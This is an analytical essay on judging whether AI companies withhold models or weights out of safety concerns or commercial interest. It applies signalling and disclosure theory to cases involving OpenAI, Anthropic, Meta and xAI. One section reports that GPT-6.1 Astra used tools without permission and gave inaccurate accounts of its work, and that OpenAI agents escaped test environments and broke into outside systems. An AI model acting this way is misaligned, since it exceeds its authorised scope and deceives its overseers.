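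With installment costs, unlike sunk costs, the sender may be able to stop paying. Suppose refusing to sell API access costs a commercial company 30 a month, or 300 over ten months. After three months it has lost 90, less than the 100 it gains by being believed. It could therefore announce an indefinite pause, gain the goodwill and start selling after three months. The pause becomes good evidence only from the fourth month. Quek notes that a sender who can stop paying may also need to tie its hands, for example by publicly promising when the payments will end.

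Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. Sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made the sender more credible only when the cost was high, while reducible costs did so even when the cost was low. The experiments measured what people believed, which may be wrong. A reducible cost distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones only if the insincere ones can't recover the money, and an AI developer that invests in interpretability can sell the results whatever its motive.

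### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

*Decoding Intentions* compares two attempts by AI companies to show that they took safety seriously. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a long account of the risks it had found in testing. Anthropic had delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. CSET judged Anthropic's signal more successful. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so OpenAI could hardly dismiss the comparison as coming from a rival.

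Researchers studying GPT-4's risks welcomed the system card, but CSET considered it less convincing as a sign of OpenAI's commitment because the company had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a quiet research preview and published no comparable safety testing with it, presumably because other customers were already using the underlying model. The public response was so large that competitors rushed to catch up, starting the kind of race OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. Google, for example, set up a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster.

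The system card was also weak evidence because the company gave up little by publishing it. The card took staff time and meant admitting some faults, but business customers like to know a product's faults before they buy, so a purely commercial company might well have published one.

CSET classed Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up revenue for as long as it waited and could not recover it. It is less clear how much revenue that was. Before ChatGPT, nobody knew how many people would pay for a chatbot, so a company could postpone one without expecting to lose much. Yoder's work on states also suggests that a rising state's early behaviour is a poor guide to its later intentions, because a state that cooperates while it is weak may stop when it has more power. Anthropic was a small company at the time of the delay, and by 2024 it was less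 willing to wait for others. In a discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The company said it had none, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at its release. If the report is accurate, the delay was evidence of Anthropic's attitude at the time, but did not commit the company to delaying again.

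### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that the model was so good at finding security holes that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations, and Anthropic paid for their access.

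If Anthropic's explanation is true, it gave up sales to let defenders repair their software before criminals had similar tools. A less flattering reading is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone and presented the shortage as caution. *Claude Mythos*, on the fan site claudefa.st, lists a price of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, one person's guide on mythos.one, gives $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5.1, a model Anthropic released to everyone in September. The higher price fits a model that was expensive to run, although a company might also charge more for a specialised tool with few buyers.

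The other reading is that Anthropic wanted publicity. "Too dangerous to release" is a good advertisement for a model's abilities, and any software company would like to have the partners as customers. In a personal essay, Jooyeol Kim groups the restricted access with Anthropic's moral branding and its credibility with investors, and argues that together they give the company control over who gets what. Kim accepts that Anthropic may sincerely want safer AI, and says the essay tracks access and does not try to infer motives.

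A company with neither worry about misuse nor a shortage of computers would have lost only the difference between what Mythos could earn and what Anthropic's existing models were earning. That may not have been much. Willison (2026) relays a Financial Times story under the headline that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. The same story gives Anthropic's annualised revenue as $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July, so the company was growing quickly in any case. These figures come from later in the year and are weak evidence of what security companies would have paid in April, but they make it hard to argue that the loss was enormous.

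The terms of access are better evidence of Anthropic's motives than the size of its sacrifice. A company short of computing power would have sold its limited supply to the highest bidders, but Anthropic paid for its partners to use the model. This is evidence against a shortage being the whole explanation. It isn't evidence against a publicity motive, since a company seeking attention would also pay for Apple and Google to try its product.

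By September, Anthropic was selling the same model in two forms, according to mythos.one. The public one, Fable 5.1, refuses high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or passes them to a weaker model. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations may use it. A request takes about as much computing in either form, so a shortage of computing can't explain why Anthropic vets users only for Mythos. Publicity doesn't explain it well either, because a routine restriction attracts much less attention than an unreleased model. A commercial company might still keep the restriction, since an attack carried out with its model would be bad for business. If nine in ten safety-minded companies would vet users and four in ten commercial ones would, the likelihood ratio is 2.25, which raises a 50% probability that Anthropic is safety-minded to 69%.

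It is less clear how long Anthropic meant to withhold the April model, and a short delay would cost the company little. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, says the company did not intend to release it to the public, while claudefa.st mentions an eventual broad release but gives no date. An observer in April who expected a wait of a few months should have treated the announcement as weak evidence and given it more weight as the months passed.

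### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. In late September it said it would not, because the model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. The model sometimes used outside tools and services without asking permission, and in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

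OpenAI gave up improvements that customers want when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. The decision also came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has unveiled products before.

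But the faults would have mattered even to a company that cared only about money. A firm that gives an AI agent access to its systems doesn't want the agent to exceed its instructions and then misreport what it did. OpenAI also kept its existing models on sale. In December, it agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. It will build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as the shelved one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, so it could recover much of the money it had spent and largely reduce the cost of shelving the model. Suppose the new version would have earned 60 more than the old one before a corrected version was ready, and complaints and repairs would have cost 40. A commercial company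 would then lose only 20 by shelving it, far less than the 100 it might gain by being believed.

OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to look careful that month. Its agents had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare. They had also targeted websites of two US government agencies. Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, citing Sam Altman's own call for the industry to slow down. A company in that position might shelve a profitable model just to calm its critics.

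The separation condition fails on both sides, because shelving the model cost a commercial company little and such a company had much to gain from being believed. A company with either motive would probably have done the same. Jain's explanation could still be true, and her account of the tests is specific enough to be plausible. If eight in ten safety-minded companies and six in ten commercial ones would have shelved the model, the likelihood ratio is 1.33, and someone who gave the safety motive a 50% probability would raise it to 57%.

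### From withheld products to withheld weights

Neither company was deciding whether to publish weights. Anthropic never publishes them, and OpenAI was planning to launch Astra in its own products. Withholding a product is evidence of how cautious a company is in general, but a further inference is needed to connect that caution to keeping weights closed.

If Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous to sell even through an API, where it could filter requests and cut off users, it presumably thought releasing the weights more dangerous still. In that case, safety would have been enough reason to keep them private. Commercial interest might have been enough too, since Anthropic also keeps the weights of its much weaker models private, and danger is a poor explanation for that. Mythos therefore looks most like a case where either reason would have sufficed. The safety inference doesn't extend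 to the weaker models, because a company can withhold one model's weights out of fear and the others' to protect its business.

The step is longer for GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain was worried about what the model did while it worked for an honest customer, whereas the usual argument against publishing weights is that dishonest people would misuse them. The two worries overlap a little, since a developer can't recall a faulty model once others have downloaded it. But a company could take the first worry very seriously and still keep its weights closed entirely for revenue. Yoder describes the same problem between states. When one state makes a reassuring gesture, the others often can't tell which issue motivated it, or what it implies about the issue they care about most. The ratio of 1.33 was for caution in general. For the motive behind OpenAI's closed weights it should be lower, perhaps 1.1, which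 would move someone from 50% to 52%.

### Did xAI keep its promises?

Elon Musk has promised several times to publish the weights of xAI's Grok models, and he has usually said when. Giving a date is an attempt to commit oneself publicly, because everyone can see when the promise has been broken. TRT World's *Elon Musk's xAI to release ChatGPT rival Grok publicly* reported his statement in March 2024 that xAI would open-source Grok "this week", and the company published Grok-1 that month. Early in August 2025 he said the company would open-source Grok 2 the following week. It did so later that month, although Musk called the model Grok 2.5, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry uses the earlier name and confirms that the weights are on Hugging Face.

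Musk wrote in the same August 2025 post that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", which meant February 2026. That month a user asked him whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes", according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). He gave no new date and gave up nothing by answering. About a year after the original promise, xAI had still not published the model, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. That source is weak because it summarizes a Reddit discussion, and xAI may have published the weights since.

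The two promises that Musk kept, though not quite to the day, were easy to keep because he made them when publication was days or weeks away and xAI had probably already decided to publish. Only the Grok 3 promise could have made the company release weights it later wanted to keep closed, and it didn't. Breaking it seems to have brought xAI only some annoyed posts. A contract that owed customers a refund if the weights failed to appear would have been a much stronger commitment.

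The missed date alone doesn't show why xAI held the weights back, because Musk misses deadlines of all kinds. In June 2026 he said that new models trained from scratch would appear every month for the rest of the year. By late September, releases had not kept that pace, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. Under his leadership, xAI would probably have missed the February deadline whether its priority was safety or profit.

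The form of the promise is more revealing, because Musk named a date six months ahead and attached no conditions. A company that had kept Grok 3 closed because of the danger would more likely have made publication depend on test results, or on whether others had published something equivalent. TechBriefly describes xAI's pattern as opening a model once its successor is stable, which is when a company that sells access has least to lose. If two in ten safety-minded companies and five in ten commercial ones would make such a promise, the likelihood ratio is 0.4, and someone who began with 50% confidence that safety was the motive should fall to 29%.

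Safety is also a poor explanation for the continued delay. Grok 3 dates from February 2025, and much stronger open models were available by August 2026, so releasing its weights then would have added little danger. That leaves inertia and commercial reasons, such as protecting methods that xAI still uses.

xAI's reasons for publishing the earlier models are just as uncertain. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presents the August 2025 release as part of a contest with Chinese developers over who gives away the best models. Musk has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he published the weights anyway. Since those models were already behind the frontier, his warnings and his releases are compatible, and the releases are weak evidence about what xAI would do with a dangerous model.

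### When restraint earns applause

When outsiders praise a company for its caution, they make that caution harder to interpret. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explained why in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006). People do good things partly because they care about the result and partly because they want others to think well of them. When a good act brings a larger reward, in money or reputation, more people do it for the reward, so observers learn less about whether any one of them cares.

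A simplified version of their argument shows how fast the evidence weakens. Suppose a company's caution equals its concern for safety plus its concern for its image multiplied by *x*, the amount of publicity that caution attracts. Suppose also that the two concerns vary equally across companies and are unrelated. When an observer sees a company that is more cautious than average, the share of the difference that the observer should put down to concern for safety is

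1 / (1 + *x*²)

With no publicity, *x* is 0 and the share is 100%. The share falls to 50% when *x* is 1 and to 20% when *x* is 2. The company may be just as sincere in all three cases, but the observer has less reason to think so as *x* rises. In Bénabou and Tirole's fuller model, the reward depends on what observers conclude, so a sceptical audience makes posing less worthwhile.

The same reasoning applies to openness. In July 2026 users discovered that xAI's coding tool could upload everything in a folder to the company's servers, and one reported losing control of passwords and private documents that way. A day after the backlash, xAI published the tool's entire code under a permissive licence. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, presumed that the company was responding to the criticism. xAI had an unusually strong reason to repair its reputation that day, so the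 release is weak evidence that it values openness for its own sake.

Bénabou and Tirole also showed that the meaning of an act depends on how many others do it. When few companies make a sacrifice, those that do earn honour and the rest lose little. Once nearly all of them make it, observers learn almost nothing from a company that takes part, and refusing carries a stigma. A pledge to test models for dangerous abilities might have distinguished a company when such pledges were rare. After every large developer has signed one, observers learn more from a company that withdraws than from one that stays.

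A company's desire for good publicity has the least influence on acts it never expected anyone to notice. Suppose a developer turned down a large customer because it distrusted the customer's plans for the model, and told nobody, but a former employee mentioned it years later. The company could not have hoped to gain much admiration or credibility by refusing. This refusal would be better evidence of concern about misuse than an announced one that cost the same amount.

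## Reading what a company discloses, to whom, and what it leaves out

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to publish has usually run tests and could share the results. When it keeps them private, outsiders can ask what it would have lost by publishing them. They can also compare what the company told the public with what it told investors, and occasionally with what its founders wrote to one another privately.

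### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller who can prove the quality of his goods gains little by keeping quiet about it. Grossman's paper was *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom's was *Good News and Bad News*. They assumed that the seller could stay silent but couldn't fake the proof, and that providing it cost him nothing.

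Suppose a developer has closed a model and wants the public to believe the model was dangerous. Its tests gave a danger score between 0 and 100, and the public thinks every score is equally likely. If no developer published its score, the public would assume the average, 50, so any developer with a higher score would gain by publishing. Once those developers publish, the public knows the remaining scores are 50 or less and lowers its guess to 25. Developers with scores between 25 and 50 then have a reason to publish too, and the guess falls to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. The public should therefore take silence to mean that the tests found no danger.

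"Bad news" here means whatever the company would rather its audience didn't know. For a company defending its decision to keep a model's weights closed, the bad news is that the model was harmless.

### When a company has a good excuse

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), asked what happens if publishing has a proprietary cost, meaning that rivals can use the information against the company. Suppose each developer would give up 20 points of public belief to keep its test report from rivals. A developer that scores 40 then does equally well either way, because publishing gets it 40 − 20 = 20 and silence gets it 20, the average of the scores from 0 to 40. Only developers with higher scores publish. If developers would give up 50 points or more, none of them publish, and the public learns nothing from silence.

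In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye looked at a different excuse for silence, which is that a company may have nothing to disclose and usually can't prove it. Suppose one developer in four has run no tests. It stays silent, and its model would score 50 on average. Of the three that ran tests, on average one has a score below 33 and also stays silent, so that it can pass for untested. Its score averages about 17. The public can't tell the two silent developers apart, so it assumes a score of (50 + 17) / 2, or about 33, for both.

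| Situation | Developers that publish | What the public should assume about a silent one |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and everyone has results | All with a score above 0 | 0 |
| Publishing costs 20 | Those above 40 | 20 |
| Publishing costs 50 or more | None | 50 |
| Publishing is free, but one in four has no results | Those above 33 | 33 |

### A company that cites danger and publishes no tests

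A company that says its tests found a danger has admitted that it has results, so it can't use Dye's excuse of having none to disclose. A company that speaks of danger only in general terms may never have run tests. Its fear could still be sincere, which is what matters for motive, but a sincerely worried company would have had a strong reason to test.

Verrecchia's excuse covers part of what a company might publish. The questions and answers from a test of biological knowledge could help someone who wants to make a weapon, and a description of how testers drew out the model's abilities could help rivals. The company could avoid both risks by publishing only a summary with its model's score, the score of the best downloadable model, and the score at which it would have been willing to release the weights. Refusing to publish that summary is therefore stronger evidence against the safety explanation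 than refusing to publish the tests.

The reasoning also works only if the company wants everyone to believe the same thing. A developer that sells access may hide a low score from regulators and a high one from customers, so outsiders can't infer from its silence whether the score is low or high.

We can also infer less from one company's silence when the whole industry is silent. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 items of public information about their flagship models. On average, the developers met 62% of the items on capabilities and 24% of those on risks. None had published an assessment of its safeguards that outsiders could reproduce or that a third party had carried out. A developer that said little about risk in 2023, whatever its reasons, was behaving like most of its competitors.

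The same scores let us check whether companies that kept their weights private disclosed more evidence of danger, which would have justified their secrecy. The index's risk scores averaged 25% for the seven closed developers and 24% for the three open ones. The difference was much larger for data, labour, computing and the other ingredients of a model, where open developers met 53% of the items and closed ones 9%. Closed developers withheld far more of the information that rivals could copy, but disclosed about as much of the information that would have supported a safety explanation. With only three open developers, all scored in 2023, this is weak evidence about the industry.

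A company can also claim a proprietary cost more easily than it can show one. Bommasani and colleagues found that, for 82 of the 100 items, at least one developer met the requirement, so a company that calls one of those items too sensitive has to explain why a competitor could disclose it. Going to court is more convincing. xAI has sued to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose certain information about their training data, so it presumably expects disclosure to cost it more than the lawsuit. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that a panel of appeal judges appeared sceptical of the challenge in November. If the law survives, every company it covers will have to publish something, so observers will learn about the data but not which companies would have disclosed it voluntarily.

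A company's silence becomes stronger evidence the longer it lasts. Suppose a company says its tests found a danger but publishes nothing for the first month. Seven in ten safety-minded companies and eight in ten commercial ones might do that, since reports take time to write. The likelihood ratio is 0.88, which lowers the probability that the company is safety-minded from 50% to 47%. If it still hasn't released even a summary a year later, we might guess that three in ten safety-minded companies and six in ten commercial ones would stay silent that long. The ratio is then 0.5, and the probability falls from 50% to 33%.

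### Who can punish a false statement

The penalty for a false statement depends on who heard it and what they did as a result. US securities law forbids material falsehoods that mislead investors, in any medium. Elon Musk announced on social media in May 2022 that his purchase of Twitter was "temporarily on hold", and Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. In March 2026 a jury found that he had misled shareholders in two posts. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge later upheld the finding on one post and set aside the finding on the other. The $2.6 billion in the title is an estimate by the shareholders' lawyer. No court has ordered Musk to pay it, and he has appealed.

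Statements about open weights rarely have a clear effect on a share price. Meta's shares rose about 9% on the day it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, but The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026) notes that the whole market was rallying. An investor who wanted to sue over a misleading explanation for closing a model would struggle to show a loss.

| Where the company says it | What a falsehood can cost | What the speaker wants the audience to think |
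|---|---|---|
| Public essay or interview | Usually embarrassment, or a fraud claim if investors traded on a false fact | The company acts for everyone's benefit |
| Earnings call | Fraud claims by investors, though the law shields forecasts that come with proper warnings | The decision will make money |
| Annual report | Fraud claims, and prosecution of executives who knowingly certify a false report | The company has warned of every risk |
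| Private email | Little, unless a court later releases it | Whatever helps the writer win the argument |

These penalties mostly apply to statements of fact. A prosecutor can prove that a company sold something it claimed not to sell, but would find it very hard to prove that "we kept the weights private for safety" was false. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as a promise to take safety seriously. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is more relevant because it forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Even that law applies more easily to a false statement about the danger than to a false statement that the danger was why a company kept its weights closed.

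Legal liability therefore makes an earnings call a good source for the facts behind a motive, such as whether the company sells access. For the motive itself, the audience's preferences matter more, and investors like to hear that a decision will make money. A commercial reason is therefore more persuasive in a public essay, where it is less flattering, than on an earnings call. In filings, companies list every risk they can think of because the law punishes a missing warning more than an unnecessary one, so a sentence about misuse in an annual report is weak evidence that anybody in the company was worried about it.

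### Meta's reasons, from Llama to Muse Spark

On an earnings call on 1 February, Meta (2024) said it gave away its Llama models as general infrastructure and kept its own products proprietary. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that this benefited the company because outside scrutiny made open software safer and cheaper to run, as VentureBeat reported. He also said that Meta could more easily absorb other people's improvements if its model became an industry standard, and that openness helped it recruit. Meta had also given safety as a reason to publish when it released Llama 2 in 2023, saying that outside developers would stress-test the model and find its faults, according to Fortune (2023).

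In a public essay in July 2024, Zuckerberg gave one reason for publishing Llama that outsiders could check later. He wrote that selling AI was not Meta's business, so publishing the model did not undercut its revenue (Entrepreneur quotes the passage). He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* reports, and to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Readers could already infer from the essay that Meta might change its mind if it began to sell access, because the first reason would no longer apply.

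By July 2025 Zuckerberg's tone had changed. In a public letter about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he wrote that new safety concerns would require Meta to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). On an earnings call the same day, he repeated those concerns to investors, but he also said that some models were becoming too big for most people to run and wondered whether sharing them mainly helped competitors. The letter gave only the safety reason. He may have had more time to answer on the call, but the other reason would also have looked worse in a public letter.

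Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 with its weights private and said it hoped to publish later versions. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later gave Bloomberg a more specific reason, saying in remarks quoted by Telecom Live that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially biological risk. Telecom Live's summary goes further, saying that Meta could not safely contain these risks in an open release. Wang's quoted words concern early training, and developers often reduce a risk between that stage and launch, so his words don't establish how dangerous the finished model would have been as a download, which is what matters for the closure.

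His explanation is still better evidence than a general remark about caution, because he named a field in which Meta had results, and a summary of those results could embarrass him if they were unremarkable. If 70% of safety-minded companies and 50% of commercially motivated ones would have let an executive say this, the likelihood ratio is 1.4. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that safety was the motive would then raise that to 58%.

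In July Meta began selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 through an API at what Zuckerberg called "aggressive pricing", according to *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026). He told Bloomberg that developers would pay for access, and AInauten's *Zuckerberg on Meta's AI Push* describes the model as Meta's first paid one for coding. In 2024 Zuckerberg had said that openness was cheap for Meta because it didn't sell access. That statement is the clearest case of a company naming a condition that later changed.

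He had named another condition in 2024, when he said that a big enough change in capabilities might make open release unsafe. If Wang is right, that condition changed too. Anyone with a credit card could confirm the first change, but the evidence for the second comes from tests that Meta ran itself. The order of events doesn't show which change led Meta to close Muse Spark. Meta closed the model three months before the paid API opened, but it was already letting chosen partners try an API in April, so it may have been planning to charge.

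Zuckerberg's own remarks don't fit well with Wang's. In August he told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that he worried more about centralisation than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". In September he called it "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models and not release them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, although he conceded that not everything Meta did was open source. Zuckerberg controls Meta, so if he ranks biological risk below concentrated power, biological risk alone is less likely to have kept the weights private in April. But he was promoting Meta's new open models when he said this, and it is as easy to speak in favour of openness as it is to warn of danger. His worry about concentrated power also goes back to his 2024 essay, as Fortune noted, and it didn't prevent the April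 closure.

Meta published Muse Spark Open in October while still selling access to other models, so losing its 2024 reason for openness did not lead it to close everything. Meta said the model had met its thresholds for release, put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them. If the board published its reviews, including any that blocked a release, outsiders would no longer have to rely on interviews with executives.

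### OpenAI's reasons from GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, saying people might use it for misleading news or impersonation. It published larger versions in steps and released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product built on GPT-2 to protect, and it published once it thought the danger was smaller than it had feared, as we would expect if safety was the reason. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and the announcement did attract attention.

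In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a commercial API and explained why it hadn't published the weights. It said that selling access would pay for its research, that the models were too large for most organisations to run anyway, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. It listed revenue first even though the public would have preferred to hear about safety, which is good reason to believe that revenue mattered. The safety reason could also be true. It was a reason for choosing an API over a download, whereas the safety reason OpenAI gave in 2019 was a reason for releasing nothing.

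OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that omitted the model's size, its training data and the computing used to train it. The report cited both "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, told The Verge that week that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, but that this would change. He also predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was "just not wise".

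Sutskever's ranking is strong evidence because he put competition first even though he believed in the safety argument and had good reason to put that first. His remark was about technical details, not weights, but a company that hides a model's size from competitors has to hide its weights too.

What OpenAI did publish is consistent with what he said. In the index by Bommasani and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 100% for capabilities, 57% for risks and 14% for computing. OpenAI wrote at length about the model's dangers and said almost nothing about how it had built the model. The best explanation is that information about the dangers was much less useful to Google than information about how to build the model.

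### What the Musk lawsuit brought out

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it, sued the company in February 2024. He claimed that it was secretive about GPT-4 for commercial reasons, not for safety. OpenAI replied in March by publishing some of its founders' old emails.

In an email dated 2 January 2016, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He was responding to an article which argued that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe system first. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, he thought sharing was still the right strategy for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

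OpenAI was about three weeks old and had nothing to sell, so the email is evidence that at least one founder wanted secrecy for safety before revenue could have been the reason. It is also evidence against OpenAI's public account of itself. The founders had just said they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish, without mentioning that they might stop or that openness was partly a way to hire people. In 2016, someone who relied on the public statement would have made a worse forecast of OpenAI's openness than someone who had read the email.

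But OpenAI chose which emails to print, which weakens the evidence. Suppose any given founder's email had a 20% chance of sounding like this one if the founders cared about safety, and a 10% chance if they cared about money. An email like this, picked at random, would give a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of safety. If the company can instead search through 20 emails and publish the best, it will find at least one like this with a probability of 99% if the founders cared about safety and 88% if they cared about money, so the ratio drops to about 1.1. Sutskever's public remarks in 2023 help a little, because he was still making the same argument seven years later. He left OpenAI in 2024, so his views are a poor guide to the company's decisions after that.

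Litigation partly corrects for this selection, because the opposing side can also search the company's files. Musk's lawyers had a strong incentive to find an internal message admitting that safety was a pretext. The private notes that came out included a 2017 entry in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry shows that a founder was thinking about money, but he was writing about the company's structure, not about publishing models. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, if an opponent could publish a damning document but doesn't, it probably doesn't have one. That inference is fairly weak here, because the claims that reached trial concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the lawyers had less need for messages about weights.

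The court has not decided whose account is right. In May 2026 a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had brought his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains that the jurors therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission. The verdict is not proof that the company was sincere. Musk asked for a separate final judgment so he could appeal at once, but by about October the court had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal.

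The rest of the case is now about competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, partly through an exclusive technology licence, and the judge has doubted their claims because the AI industry is so competitive. The licence is relevant to motive because OpenAI could hardly have sold Microsoft exclusive rights to a model and let everyone else download it. Documents about its terms could show whether the deal ruled out open weights. But the judge has appointed a mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute, and if the two sides settle, the public may never see those documents.

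## Testing whether the timing means anything

When no document shows why a company closed a model, observers often look at what else was happening at the time. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* says OpenAI decided to make its models proprietary after getting $1 billion from Microsoft, which hints that the investment caused the decision. The dates fit that explanation badly. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in February 2019, five months before Microsoft invested, and published the full model that November, more than three months after the investment. It began offering GPT-3 through a commercial API in June 2020, eleven months after the deal, and Microsoft's money may well have influenced that decision. But AI companies raise money, sign partners and launch products so often that almost any closure will come soon after one of these events.

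### Dating the decision and listing the events

A company decides to close a model before it tells anyone, sometimes long before. Training takes months, and selling access also requires setting prices and building systems to serve customers. The first step is therefore to date the decision to between the last time the company seemed to intend to publish the weights and the day it announced the closure.

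The second step is to list every event that could have given the company a commercial reason to keep its weights closed, such as investments, large partnerships, stock market listings and launches of paid products. The list should follow a rule, such as including every investment above a certain size, because otherwise people can pick the events that fit what they already believe. For example, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019, 25 days after it withheld GPT-2. A sceptic who already suspects a commercial motive would include that event, while someone who counts only outside investments would find nothing that month. Ideally, the person who draws up the list doesn't know when the closures happened.

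The third step is to decide, before looking at the gaps, how close in time an event has to be to count as a match. Otherwise an analyst can choose a window just wide enough to include the event they had in mind. Whether the event should come before or after the decision depends on the theory. If the theory is that new investors demanded the closure, only events before the decision can support it. If the theory is that the company wanted to impress investors, the event should come afterwards.

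### How often chance produces a match

Suppose a company has *r* events a year that fall at random, and we count a match when a closure comes within *w* days of one on either side. The window is 2*w* days long and contains 2*wr*/365 events on average. The probability that it contains at least one is

chance of a match = 1 − exp(−2*wr*/365)

If safety explains a closure and the timing has nothing to do with the company's finances, the chance of a match within a 30-day window is still 0.56 for a company with five events a year and 0.15 for a company with one. Under the commercial explanation, the probability of a match can't be higher than 1. So the likelihood ratio for commerce over safety is at most 1/0.56, or about 1.8, at five events a year, and about 6.6 at one. After seeing a match, someone who began at even odds could raise the probability of the commercial explanation to at most 64%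 in the first case and 87% in the second.

The table shows this upper limit for other windows.

| Window on either side | 1 event a year | 5 events a year | 10 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 26.6 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| 30 days | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 90 days | 2.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A real match is worth less than the limit, because many commercially motivated companies would close a model at some other time. Suppose a share *a* of them close in response to an event and the rest do it on any day of the year. If *p* is the chance of a match from the formula, the likelihood ratio for commerce is

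1 − *a* + *a*/*p*

If *a* is 0.3, the ratio for a match falls from 1.8 to 1.2 at five events a year, and from 6.6 to 2.7 at one. A closure that matches no event has a ratio of 1 − *a*, or 0.7, which slightly favours safety.

Companies also like to group their news. A developer that keeps a model closed for safety will still launch it at a conference or alongside a new partner, because more people will notice. Its closures will then coincide with events more often than random days would, which lowers the true ratio further.

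### Alibaba and events that come at regular intervals

The formula assumes that events fall at random, but some follow a calendar. As a listed company, Alibaba reports its results every quarter. The reports come about 91 days apart, so windows of 30 days on either side of them don't overlap, and together they cover 240 days of the year, or 66%. The formula would give only 48%, because the windows around random events sometimes overlap. For regular events it's better to count the covered days directly.

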